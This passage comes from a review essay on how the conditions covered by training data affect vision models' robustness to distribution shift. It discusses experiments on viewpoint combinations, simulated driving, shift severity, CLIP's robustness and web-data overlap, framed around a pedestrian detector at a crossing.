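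As the number of training combinations rose, the networks got much better at the five combinations they had never seen and somewhat worse at the ones they had seen. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes. Madan and colleagues also checked that the gain did not come merely from training angles being closer to the test angles.

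Every training set showed all the cars and all the angles equally often. Only the coverage of combinations changed, and it made a large difference. The networks did not need to see every combination, but seeing each car and each angle somewhere was not enough for the best results. This suggests that images of snow at dusk could help the detector at the crossing with rain at dusk, because they show that dusk can occur in more than one kind of weather.

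Madan and colleagues explain the gain by specialisation among the network's artificial neurons. A neuron that responds to Thunderbirds from any angle is useful for naming a car in a new view. To measure this, they combined two scores:

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

Suppose a neuron's average activity is 0.8 for Thunderbirds and 0.2 for other cars. Its selectivity is the difference divided by the sum, or 0.6. If its activity for Thunderbirds ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across the angles, its invariance is 1 minus that range, or 0.8. Its specialisation is the square root of selectivity times invariance, or about 0.69. Networks trained on more combinations of car and angle had higher specialisation scores. Scores were also higher when separate networks identified the car and the angle than when one network did both, and the separate networks did far better on unseen combinations.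 But the researchers did not set the neurons' specialisation directly, so the evidence that specialisation causes the improvement is weaker than the evidence that more combinations help.

Four years later, in the thesis *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan (2024) claimed more generally that data diversity is a third driver of performance on unfamiliar data, besides dataset size and network design. The car experiments support this for two factors at a time. They did not include images with several objects or objects that change shape, both of which are present at a crossing full of pedestrians.

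### More images or wider coverage

Madan's experiments kept the number of images fixed and varied the coverage. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, also did the reverse. They used an image generator, a program that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture of, say, a dog or a lorry. They drew the training images from one region of the possible lists and the test images from a region that only partly overlapped with it. They defined the intensity of a shift as

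intensity = 1 − (size of the overlap ÷ size of the test region)

If a quarter of the test region lies outside the training region, the intensity is 0.25. The pictures looked much the same to people at every intensity, but every classifier became less accurate as the intensity rose.

Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference to a CNN's robustness. When Friedman and Chowers drew the training images from the whole space instead, the network lost no accuracy under the shift. This was nearly guaranteed, since the test images no longer came from outside the training region. The doubling result is more informative for a developer, because it corresponds to running the camera at the crossing for more dry weeks. Augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, made every network more robust, but accuracy still fell by around 10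 per cent.

Friedman and Chowers also measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the average distance. Unlike Madan's viewpoints, the directions in which they moved the test images don't correspond to named conditions, so a developer could not use the results to decide whether to collect more footage of rain.

Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, studied distance in a simpler task, where they could control it exactly. Their networks estimated the height of the shorter of two marked bars in a bar chart as a fraction of the taller. The researchers divided the fractions from 0.06 to 0.99 into 94 bins and set aside 19 for testing. They then chose 28 other bins for training in four ways: at random, spread as widely as possible, as far as possible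 from the test values, or all from the low end.

With 28 bins, random and widely spread values both gave an average error of about 0.011. Even values chosen to be far from the test values gave an error of only 0.013, probably because 28 bins leave few large gaps. Networks trained on values from the low end did badly. Their error was just 0.008 on test values within the range they had seen, but above that range it grew almost linearly.

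How the researchers chose the training values mattered more when they used only three. The error rose to 0.146 with randomly chosen values, but only to 0.073 with spread-out ones (roughly the lowest, the middle and the highest). Across 80 training runs, the correlation between a network's error and the average distance from test values to the nearest training value was 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 when the researchers varied the height of the taller bar instead of the ratio, and 0.97 both for counting cells in simulated microscope images and for counting points in network diagrams.

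A team that can make only a few recordings should therefore start with the extremes and then fill the largest gap. This works for conditions with a natural scale, such as light level or a pedestrian's distance from the camera.

### Pose, background, size, position and light

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) placed 3D models of 2,700 objects in 54 classes on photographic backgrounds and varied five factors, separately and together, to produce about 7 million images. Eleven pretrained networks then learned to classify the objects from images in a standard setting (for example, with each object in its usual pose). The researchers tested the networks on new objects of the same classes, first in the standard setting and then with one factor changed.

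They trained each network in two ways. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network to the new task, while linear evaluation adjusts only a final layer. In the standard setting, average accuracy was 82.7 per cent with fine-tuning and 72.3 per cent with linear evaluation. Changing a factor reduced these averages by the following amounts.

| Factor changed | Loss after fine-tuning (percentage points) | Loss in linear evaluation (percentage points) |
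|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Background | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| Size | 20.2 | 22.7 |
| Position | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Colour of the light | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that augmentation explains the difference between factors. A developer can imitate a new position by shifting the image sideways, or new lighting by changing its colours, but can't show the back of an object by editing a picture of its front. If this is right, developers should spend their collection budget on images that editing can't produce. For the crossing, those would include images of people who have fallen over, a change of pose that matters a great deal for safety.

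The researchers then varied some of the training images of every object from the standard setting. This improved robustness for all five factors, but pose and size still caused large losses even when half of the images varied, so a few images of fallen pedestrians would probably not be enough.

Varying only a few of the training objects made the models less robust than varying none. When no objects varied in training, changing the position or the lighting colour lowered accuracy by about 5 and 2 points, respectively. When 5 per cent of the objects varied, the loss rose to nearly 40 points. It shrank again as more objects varied, and for some factors it was minimal once half of them did. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, meaning that the networks learned details of the few varied objects instead of a general rule. A training set can therefore include more conditions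 and still produce a less robust model.

### One, two and three driving environments

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, applied the same approach to driving. Their networks receive an image from a car's camera and produce steering and throttle commands. The car drives in VISTA, a simulator that creates scenes from recordings of real drives. The test is closed-loop, so each command changes the next camera image, and small steering errors can build up until the car leaves its lane. An episode lasts 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or just under seven seconds, and counts as a success if the car completes it. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each environment.

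They described an environment by five factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). These factors allow 96 combinations, and they tested some of those the simulator could provide. The basic training environment was a rural scene on a dry summer day with cars (RSuDDC in the paper). They measured success in environments that differed from the training environment in one, two or three factors.

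The network's design made a large difference. After training on 14 recordings from the basic environment, a simple fully connected network succeeded in 36.9 per cent of episodes in unfamiliar environments, a CNN in 40.4 per cent, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other, in 57.2 per cent. Giving the transformer 16 consecutive frames instead of one reduced its success rate to 49.2 per cent.

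The best results came from adding a large pretrained network to process the image first. Success rose to 84.0 per cent with DINO, 86.4 per cent with CLIP and 88.5 per cent with BLIP-2. BLIP-2 is too slow to steer a real car, because it took about 2.4 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres in that time. These networks had also been trained on huge image collections, which presumably included cities and nights, so the "unfamiliar" conditions were new only to the driving part of the system.

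On average across the models, moving from countryside to city reduced success by about 31 per cent, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10 per cent, and rain reduced it by 7 per cent. Rain may be less harmful here than at the crossing because a car can stay on the road for seven seconds without recognising a pedestrian.

Mallak and Maalouf then trained the BLIP-2 system on one, two or three environments. They started with the basic one, then added the same conditions at night, and then the city by day. The table shows the success rates in percent, with a dash where they reported no result.

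| Test environment | One training environment | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer, dry, day, cars (original) | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Rural, summer, dry, day, animals | 97.3 | 96.2 | 96.9 |
| Rural, summer, dry, night, cars | 92.1 | In training | In training |
| Rural, summer, dry, night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Rural, spring, dry, day, cars | 98.2 | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| Rural, spring, dry, day, animals | 99.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
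| Rural, autumn, dry, day, cars | 96.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Rural, autumn, dry, day, animals | 99.2 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Rural, winter, snow, day, cars | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| Rural, winter, snow, day, animals | 98.7 | 99.4 | 97.7 |
| Urban, summer, dry, day, cars | 60.6 | 70.1 | In training |
| Urban, summer, dry, day, animals | 63.6 | – | 87.5 |
| Urban, summer, dry, night, cars | 84.8 | 89.2 | – |
| Urban, summer, dry, night, animals | 86.0 | – | 86.8 |
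| Urban, summer, rain, day, cars | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Urban, summer, rain, day, animals | 84.8 | 81.0 | 94.1 |

Adding a country road at night to the training environments raised the system's performance in the city by day from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent, even though it had no training in the city. Performance in the original environment fell slightly, from 100 to 98.3 per cent.

But the second environment did not make the system more robust overall. Across the twelve test environments that have results for both systems and lie outside both training sets, success rose in five and fell in seven, and the average fell from 90.5 to 90.1 per cent. The largest fall, from 86.2 to 80.8 per cent, was on country roads at night with animals, although the added footage showed country roads at night. The worst result improved, and for safety that may well matter more than the average.

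Adding city footage had a clearer effect. The system trained on three environments did better than the system trained on one in all four urban environments that allow the comparison. Daytime driving among animals improved the most, from 63.6 to 87.5 per cent. Most of the rural results fell slightly, and rural snow fell from 99.1 to 94.1 per cent. So training on city footage mainly helped in cities, including conditions that were not in the training data.

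With 100 independent pass-or-fail episodes per figure, the 9.5-point gain would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both systems drove the same routes, but differences of one or two points could easily be chance. It is also unclear whether the three training sets were the same size. Unexpectedly, the system trained on one environment did much worse in the city on dry days than at night or in rain. The scenes come from real recordings, so the dry daytime ones may have had harder streets.

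Mallak and Maalouf also report that increasing the number of recordings from 5 to 14 raised success by 11.8 points. But they compared a transformer trained on five spring recordings with one trained on 14 summer recordings, so both quantity and season changed. Training on five summer recordings gave a success rate of 52.4 per cent, so the gain from quantity alone was 4.8 points.

A similar problem affects the advice to train on winter snow if only one factor is likely to change. The network trained on snow succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes after one change, against 65 per cent for the network trained in summer. But only one environment in the table differs from rural winter snow in a single factor, with animals in place of cars. The single-factor changes from summer include night and the city. If both networks were tested in these environments, the test was much easier for the one trained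 on snow.

### How severity and combination change a condition

The label "rain" covers both drizzle and a cloudburst, so it doesn't show how severe the condition is. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, examined how much the degree of a shift matters. They added increasing random noise to images of handwritten digits in ten equal steps, and trained networks on clean images and images with the first step of noise. They used ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to improve robustness.

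For each method, they selected the networks that did best at the fourth step. With ordinary training, a small CNN scored 77.8 per cent at the fourth step, 47.7 at the fifth and 26.5 at the sixth. A much larger network scored 97.4, 84.0 and 54.8 per cent at the same steps, so a developer who tested it only up to the fourth step would have thought the problem was solved.

The ranking of methods also changed. With the small network, CAD was slightly more accurate than Mixup at the fourth step, by 94.1 to 93.2 per cent, but two steps later Mixup was ahead by 69.2 to 58.6 per cent. Li and colleagues looked at which parts of the image the networks used and found that ordinary training favoured small local details. These details identify a digit very well until the noise covers them, and then accuracy falls sharply.

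*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to realistic pictures. Its image generator had a separate slider for each of 14 shifts, so the researchers could, for example, gradually add snow to the same scene. Six shifts were weather or air conditions, such as fog and sandstorms, and eight were styles, such as cartoons and tattoos. They tested more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 images and recorded each classifier's failure point, the lowest severity at which it misclassified a given image.

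Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but in the cartoon style many occurred at around the same severity, 1.5 on the slider. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than its competitors at low severity but worse at high severity. In a separate test on ten kinds of object, a classifier stayed about 95 per cent accurate up to severity 1.5 in every kind of weather. It began to fail at 2.0, and fog had the largest effect.

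The slider doesn't correspond to a physical quantity such as metres of visibility, so nobody can use it to determine how thick fog must be to make a camera unsafe. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may change other things besides the weather. Even so, their results and those of Li and colleagues both indicate that performance at one severity doesn't reliably predict performance at a higher one.

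The developers at the crossing should therefore split "rain" into several entries, defined by how far the camera can see. If all their rain images show drizzle, a cloudburst may differ as much from the training data as a condition that nobody listed, even though cloudbursts are predictable and "rain" is on the list. Training only on cloudbursts is also unreliable. Li and colleagues report that training on strong shifts sometimes gave robustness to all the milder ones, but in other cases helped little or even did harm.

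Combining changed factors can have the same effect. In the driving study, the plain vision transformer's success rate fell from 100 per cent in its training environment to 63 per cent with one changed factor, 56 per cent with two and 49 per cent with three. The number of changed factors made little difference to the BLIP-2 system, which stayed between 87 and 90 per cent in all three cases.

Which factors change together seems to matter more. Moving to the city at night reduced success by 28.6 per cent on average, slightly less than either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting partly makes up for the darkness. Another pair of ordinary changes, from spring to summer and from day to night, reduced success by 81 per cent. The 81 per cent figure must come from networks trained in spring, which were less robust overall, so the conditions don't explain all of the difference.

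Any reasonable list of typical shifts would include rain at dusk. A cloudburst at dusk, with low sun on a wet lens, combines only conditions on that list but may occur just once in several years. Its rarity and its effect on the model would both place it near the black-swan end of the scale.

### Whether robustness carries over to other factors

Ibrahim and colleagues found that varying one factor for half of the objects slightly reduced the losses caused by the other factors, by 1 to 3 points on average. The mutual benefit was largest between position and the colour of the light. Robustness to pose improved very little when any other single factor varied, but it improved more than robustness to the other factors when all five varied together.

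The driving study is harder to interpret. Footage from country roads at night improved driving in the city by day, which looks like carry-over from one factor to another. But with the same footage, success in city rain fell slightly, from 80.7 to 78.7 per cent. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training methods that beat ordinary training under one type of shift often did badly under another. In their own experiments, CLIP models adapted to a new task were very sensitive to mild shifts that were rare in pretraining, but further training on such a shift improved the models' robustness in general.

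The strongest evidence against carry-over is that robustness learned on some classes of object mostly fails to extend to others. Ibrahim and colleagues varied one factor in training for 27 of their 54 classes and kept the rest in the standard setting. When they changed that factor for the classes that had not varied, the networks' accuracy fell by an average of 50 points, more than twice as much as when no class had varied in training. Only classes very similar to the varied ones did noticeably better.

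A false rule, like the one about yellow signs, could explain this. If the developers film cars but no pedestrians in snow, the model may learn that snow means cars. Variation in a factor helps when it occurs across all the classes, as it did when Ibrahim and colleagues found gains of 1 to 3 points. The developers should film every kind of road user in each kind of weather, even if that leaves fewer images of each.

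The experiments disagree partly because they vary different things. A developer can imitate changes in position or in the colour of the light by editing pixels, so learning to ignore one plausibly helps with the other. A street painted on a lorry, however, changes what the pixels mean. Even under favourable conditions, the average gain from carry-over was a few points, compared with losses of 20 to 50 points from a new background, size or pose. A team that has filmed its crossing in every kind of weather can reasonably expect better results in bad weather, but it has little reason to expect the detector to find the driver.

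## Comparisons of models trained on different datasets

Controlled experiments vary a few chosen conditions, usually with small or artificial datasets. To study web-scale data, researchers compare existing models, some trained on a million photographs and others on hundreds of millions. The common claim that large, diverse datasets make vision models robust comes from these comparisons. They support the claim for some shifts, but much of the benefit seems to come from training data that already contained the test conditions.

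### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary test images is usually also more accurate under a distribution shift. High accuracy in rain may therefore show only that a detector is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that subtracts this general effect. They took many models trained in the conventional way, plotted each one's accuracy under shift against its ordinary accuracy, and fitted a trend. They then defined

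effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the trend predicts from the ordinary test score

Suppose conventional pedestrian detectors with 90 per cent accuracy on dry images typically reach 70 per cent in rain, and those with 95 per cent on dry images typically reach 79 per cent in rain. A new detector scores 90 per cent on dry images and 78 per cent in rain, so its effective robustness is 78 − 70 = 8 points. Another scores 95 per cent on dry images and 78 per cent in rain, so its effective robustness is 78 − 79 = −1 point. It does slightly worse in rain than is typical for conventional detectors with the same accuracy on dry images.

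Effective robustness helps researchers find out what makes models robust, but it is a poor guide to which model to install. If two models perform equally well in rain, a city should buy the one that performs better the rest of the time, even though the other has higher effective robustness.

Models often fall very close to the trend. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 conventional models trained on ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test explained practically all the variation between models on ImageNetV2, a shifted test for which other researchers had collected new photographs by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. It explained 95 per cent of the variation on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles against random backgrounds.

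A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Random guessing is equally inaccurate on ordinary and shifted images, so mixing random guesses into a model's predictions tends to raise it above the trend. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change a technique makes to a model's accuracy on shifted images. They found that on a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarially trained versions of one common network were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version.

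### What helped in 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Many conditions were synthetic, such as blur, noise, and simulated fog or snow. Others were natural, meaning they used unaltered photographs or video frames from a different source.

Most techniques designed for robustness helped on synthetic shifts but helped little or not at all on natural ones. Across the unconventional models, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. This is a reason to doubt that drawing artificial rain on dry images will prepare a detector for real rain, although ImageNetV2 does not test weather.

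Training on more data was the main exception. One network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. These gains are small for so much data. In the best case on ImageNetV2, training with 300 million extra images reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Extra data improved results by up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, a test made of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One possible reason is that large web collections contain many paintings, while ImageNet contains almost none.

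Taori and colleagues concluded that training on "more diverse" data was the only technique that helped with several natural shifts. They did not measure diversity, but inferred its importance partly from an experiment on dataset size. Training on random subsets of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the whole lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. Keeping only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes didn't change effective robustness either. They cautioned that these subsets were all smaller than ImageNet, so size might begin to matter only in larger datasets.

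### What made CLIP robust

The debate became more pressing when OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, because it was far more robust than earlier models. CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which each represent their input as a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web, using a contrastive loss, which is lower when an image and its own caption have similar embeddings and mismatched pairs have different ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase. It can do this without labelled examples of the classes, which is known as zero-shot classification.

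CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that its robustness could have had several causes. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of images, where the images came from, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

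To test whether training with captions makes a model more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two models followed roughly the same trend on most natural distribution shifts, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

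They also ran the reverse experiment on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training was known to improve robustness. They first trained a network on the photographs without their captions, then taught it to classify using only the 11 per cent of images whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and 18.8 per cent on average under distribution shift, against 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for CLIP trained on the full set of images and captions. The captions were therefore useful mainly as an easy way to assemble and label images.

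Over a hundred variations of the test phrases improved effective robustness only when they reduced accuracy, and the improvement was about as large as mixing in random guesses would have produced. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments with random subsets to rule out the number of images. That left the source of the images, and they concluded that a more diverse training distribution was the main cause.

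The experiments on captions are convincing. The evidence against dataset size as the cause of robustness is weaker, because YFCC-15M has more than ten times as many images as ImageNet, and the random subsets were all smaller than ImageNet. Crediting diversity is also an interpretation, because Fang and colleagues showed that Flickr photographs chosen without regard to class produce more robust models than ImageNet's photographs do, but did not isolate the property responsible.

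Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, separated the effect of the loss from that of the data more directly. They built JANuS, a collection of four datasets whose images have both captions and class labels, so the same images can train either a CLIP-style model or a conventional classifier. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate when trained on small amounts of data. With at least four times as much data, the conventional classifiers were more robust. One of them, trained on 2.4 million images, was about as robust as a CLIP model that had the same type of image network and was trained on 400 million.

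Comparing Feuer and colleagues' 2.4 million images with CLIP's 400 million makes the web data look less efficient than it was. Feuer and colleagues chose images for the 100 classes they tested, an average of about 24,000 per class, while CLIP's images cover far more subjects. They also used a different main measure, average accuracy across four shifted tests, without subtracting a trend. Their result means that a few million well-chosen, labelled images may be enough for a team with a narrow task, but it doesn't show that 2.4 million images teach a network as much as 400 million.

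### Pre-training on one dataset and fine-tuning on another

Few teams train a network from scratch. The developers at the crossing would more likely download a network pre-trained on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it on their own 10,000 images. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied what kind of pre-training data makes the fine-tuned model robust.

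Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned every network on about 129,000 pictures from iWildCam and changed only the pre-training data. The pictures come from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals, and the model has to identify the animal's species from 182 options. The ordinary test uses pictures from the training cameras taken on different days, and the shifted test uses pictures from cameras that contributed no training images.

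The number of pre-training images affected robustness most. Models pre-trained on 5,000 images were no more robust than models without pre-training, but those pre-trained on 25,000 were noticeably more robust, and larger sets helped further. Finer labels were somewhat better than coarse ones, but even networks pre-trained to sort ImageNet into just five broad classes were more robust than networks without pre-training.

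Several kinds of variety made no difference. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using four times as many classes did no better than using four times as many images per class. When Ramanujan and colleagues kept the same broad classes but drew each from only a third as many subclasses (such as fewer breeds of dog), effective robustness did not change. Photographs of inanimate objects worked as well as photographs of animals, although the final task involved only animals. iNaturalist, which contains photographs of 5,089 plant and animal species, was no better than ImageNet.

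The content of the images mattered somewhat. Artificial pictures of fractals, which are repeating geometric patterns, helped much less than photographs. With 150,000 images, realistic pictures from an image generator worked about as well as photographs, but with a million they were slightly worse.

### Why the results differ

Fang and colleagues credit the diversity of the data for robustness, but Ramanujan and colleagues found that several forms of diversity were unimportant and that the number of images mattered most. Taori and colleagues, however, found that the number of images didn't affect effective robustness. These results could all be correct because the experiments differed.

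| Study | What varied | Fine-tuning on another dataset | Shifted test | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues, subset experiment | Number of ImageNet images and classes | No | New photographs of the same classes | None |
| Fang and colleagues | Source of images, captions, loss, test phrases | No | New photographs, odd angles, sketches, renditions | Large for source, little or none for the rest |
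| Feuer and colleagues | Loss and amount of data | No | New and difficult photographs, sketches, renditions | Conventional loss as good or better |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | Number, classes, subclasses and source of pre-training images | Yes | Animals at new camera traps | Largest for number |

Fang and colleagues use "diversity" to describe the difference between whole collections, such as ImageNet and YFCC, while Ramanujan and colleagues use it for the number of classes or subclasses within one collection. More breeds of dog add little variety in lighting, camera or artistic style, so it is unsurprising that adding breeds did not prepare the network for new cameras. Neither team measured condition coverage, because neither counted the conditions in its training data.

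Fine-tuning also matters. In the iWildCam experiments, every network was fine-tuned on the same 129,000 pictures, so the pre-training data could influence the result only indirectly. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned several CLIP models on iWildCam, including ones that OpenAI had trained on 400 million images, and all of these models fell on the same trend as models pre-trained on ImageNet. CLIP's advantage in Fang and colleagues' tests did not appear here, either because of the fine-tuning or because the camera-trap test is different. The result also suggests that the amount of pre-training data stops mattering for this task somewhere below the size of ImageNet or not far above it.

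The benefit of pre-training depends on the test. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that on a satellite-image dataset, pre-trained models and models trained from scratch follow the same trend. They do not know which property of iWildCam makes pre-training useful there. For the crossing, where the closest published test involves fixed cameras in new places, it seems sensible to start from any good pre-trained network and spend the remaining effort on local images. These comparisons include no similar result for weather.

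The effect of training data is hard to isolate by comparing finished models because they rarely differ in only one way. Compared with a typical ImageNet classifier, CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images, from a different source, with captions instead of labels, and often with a different network design. Taori and colleagues' results show that the dataset alone cannot explain all differences in robustness. Two models that used the same 300 million Google images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points. One had a much larger and newer design and had learned partly from its own predictions, and any of these differences could account for the gap.

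Feuer and colleagues surveyed over 650 published models and found that network design, model size, image resolution and the choice of classes could have substantial effects on robustness. Training new models specifically for a comparison removes some of these confounding factors, but changing the source of the data still changes many things at once. Flickr photographs, for example, differ from ImageNet's in subject, framing, labelling errors and other ways. To learn whether a particular condition in the data matters, researchers have to remove that condition and train again.

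### Whether web data already contained the test conditions

Most of the tests in this debate were designed for models trained on ImageNet. Sketches are new to these models, but not to models trained on images from across the web. CLIP might therefore do well on sketches simply because its training data included so many.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP embeddings to find close matches between test images and LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. About 3.1 per cent of the sketches in one test, ImageNet-Sketch, had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35 per cent of the sketches with no similar counterpart in the training data, and up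 to 69 per cent of those with duplicates.

To find out how much the matches contributed, the researchers removed them. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of the about 201 million images left after an earlier removal of redundant ones. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

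When CLIP was retrained without near-matches to the test images, its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. The retrained model scored 68.3 per cent on ordinary ImageNet images. The trend for ImageNet models predicts that a model with that score will reach about 14 per cent on sketches, so the retrained model's effective robustness was still about 31 points. Near-matches could therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

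However, the deletion left many sketches in the data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the method removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of chairs or bridges. A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural (photographs and realistic renders), renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used some of these to train classifiers to sort the rest. Renditions made up at least 7.9 per cent of the LAION images, and at least 6.4 per cent of those left after the deletions of 2023.

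They then trained CLIP models on sets of about 57 million images that differed in how many renditions they contained. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over several tests from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
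| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, although the number of training images was the same. The ratio between the first and last rows was similar for most rendition tests at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. The classifier that selected the natural images was correct about 98 per cent of the time, so a few renditions may have remained in the training data, which would make the true gap slightly larger.

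The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible if a network can combine conditions that it has seen separately, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the later result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. After the first deletion, CLIP could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and learn how sketching changes an object's appearance from sketches of other things. After the second, it had no sketches to learn from. The experiments with cars and viewpoints support this explanation, since networks did better on unseen combinations when they had seen many others.

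Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. By analogy, a detector trained on plenty of footage of people in dry weather might need relatively little rainy footage.

Coverage of the test conditions does not necessarily explain all of CLIP's robustness. On the photographic test sets, including ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on all kinds of images. Varied photographs were therefore enough for robustness to shifts between sets of photographs. But the 57 million web photographs must include many odd angles too, and nobody removed them. Removing them would be difficult, because there is no clear boundary between odd and ordinary angles. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues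 raised the same difficulty about ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that one particular network misclassified and has no single visual style.

If coverage matters, the number of examples of each concept should matter too. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) estimates how often the concepts in 17 classification tests occur in four pre-training datasets of about 3 million to 400 million images, and compares these frequencies with the zero-shot performance of CLIP models. It concludes that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept raised accuracy by 10 points, the next 10 points would take 10,000 examples and the 10 after that 100,000.

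This pattern suggests that accuracy on rare conditions will improve slowly. A web crawl ten times larger contains about ten times as many pictures of wheelchair users in the rain, which would raise accuracy on them by only one more step. Comparing frequency and accuracy across concepts can't prove that frequency is the cause, because common things may also be easier to recognise. The experiments that removed renditions are stronger evidence, but for only one kind of shift.

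### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can also leave the training data unchanged and test models on images unlikely to appear on the web. For years, the standard test of robustness to corrupted images was ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression artefacts to photographs. Web data contain many blurred and compressed pictures, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces these corruptions with six highly artificial distortions, each at five intensities. It applies them to photographs of 16 broad classes, such as birds, boats and chairs, producing over 130,000 test images.

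A large network pre-trained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised 99.8 per cent of the undistorted photographs. The table shows its accuracy on the distorted ones before and after further training on about 336,000 images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | What it does | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
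| Glitch | Shifts strips of the image and its colours | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the image from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other pictures | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The network did better than chance, which is about 6 per cent accuracy, on all six distortions. This counts against the view that web-trained models can handle only the conditions in their training data. But training specifically on the distortions still helped a great deal, raising the network's average accuracy by about 30 points.

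Li, Klein and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. The best models matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three, including the stickers. People still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on distorted images. The models made different mistakes from people, so a person checking the test images could not necessarily predict which ones a model would miss.

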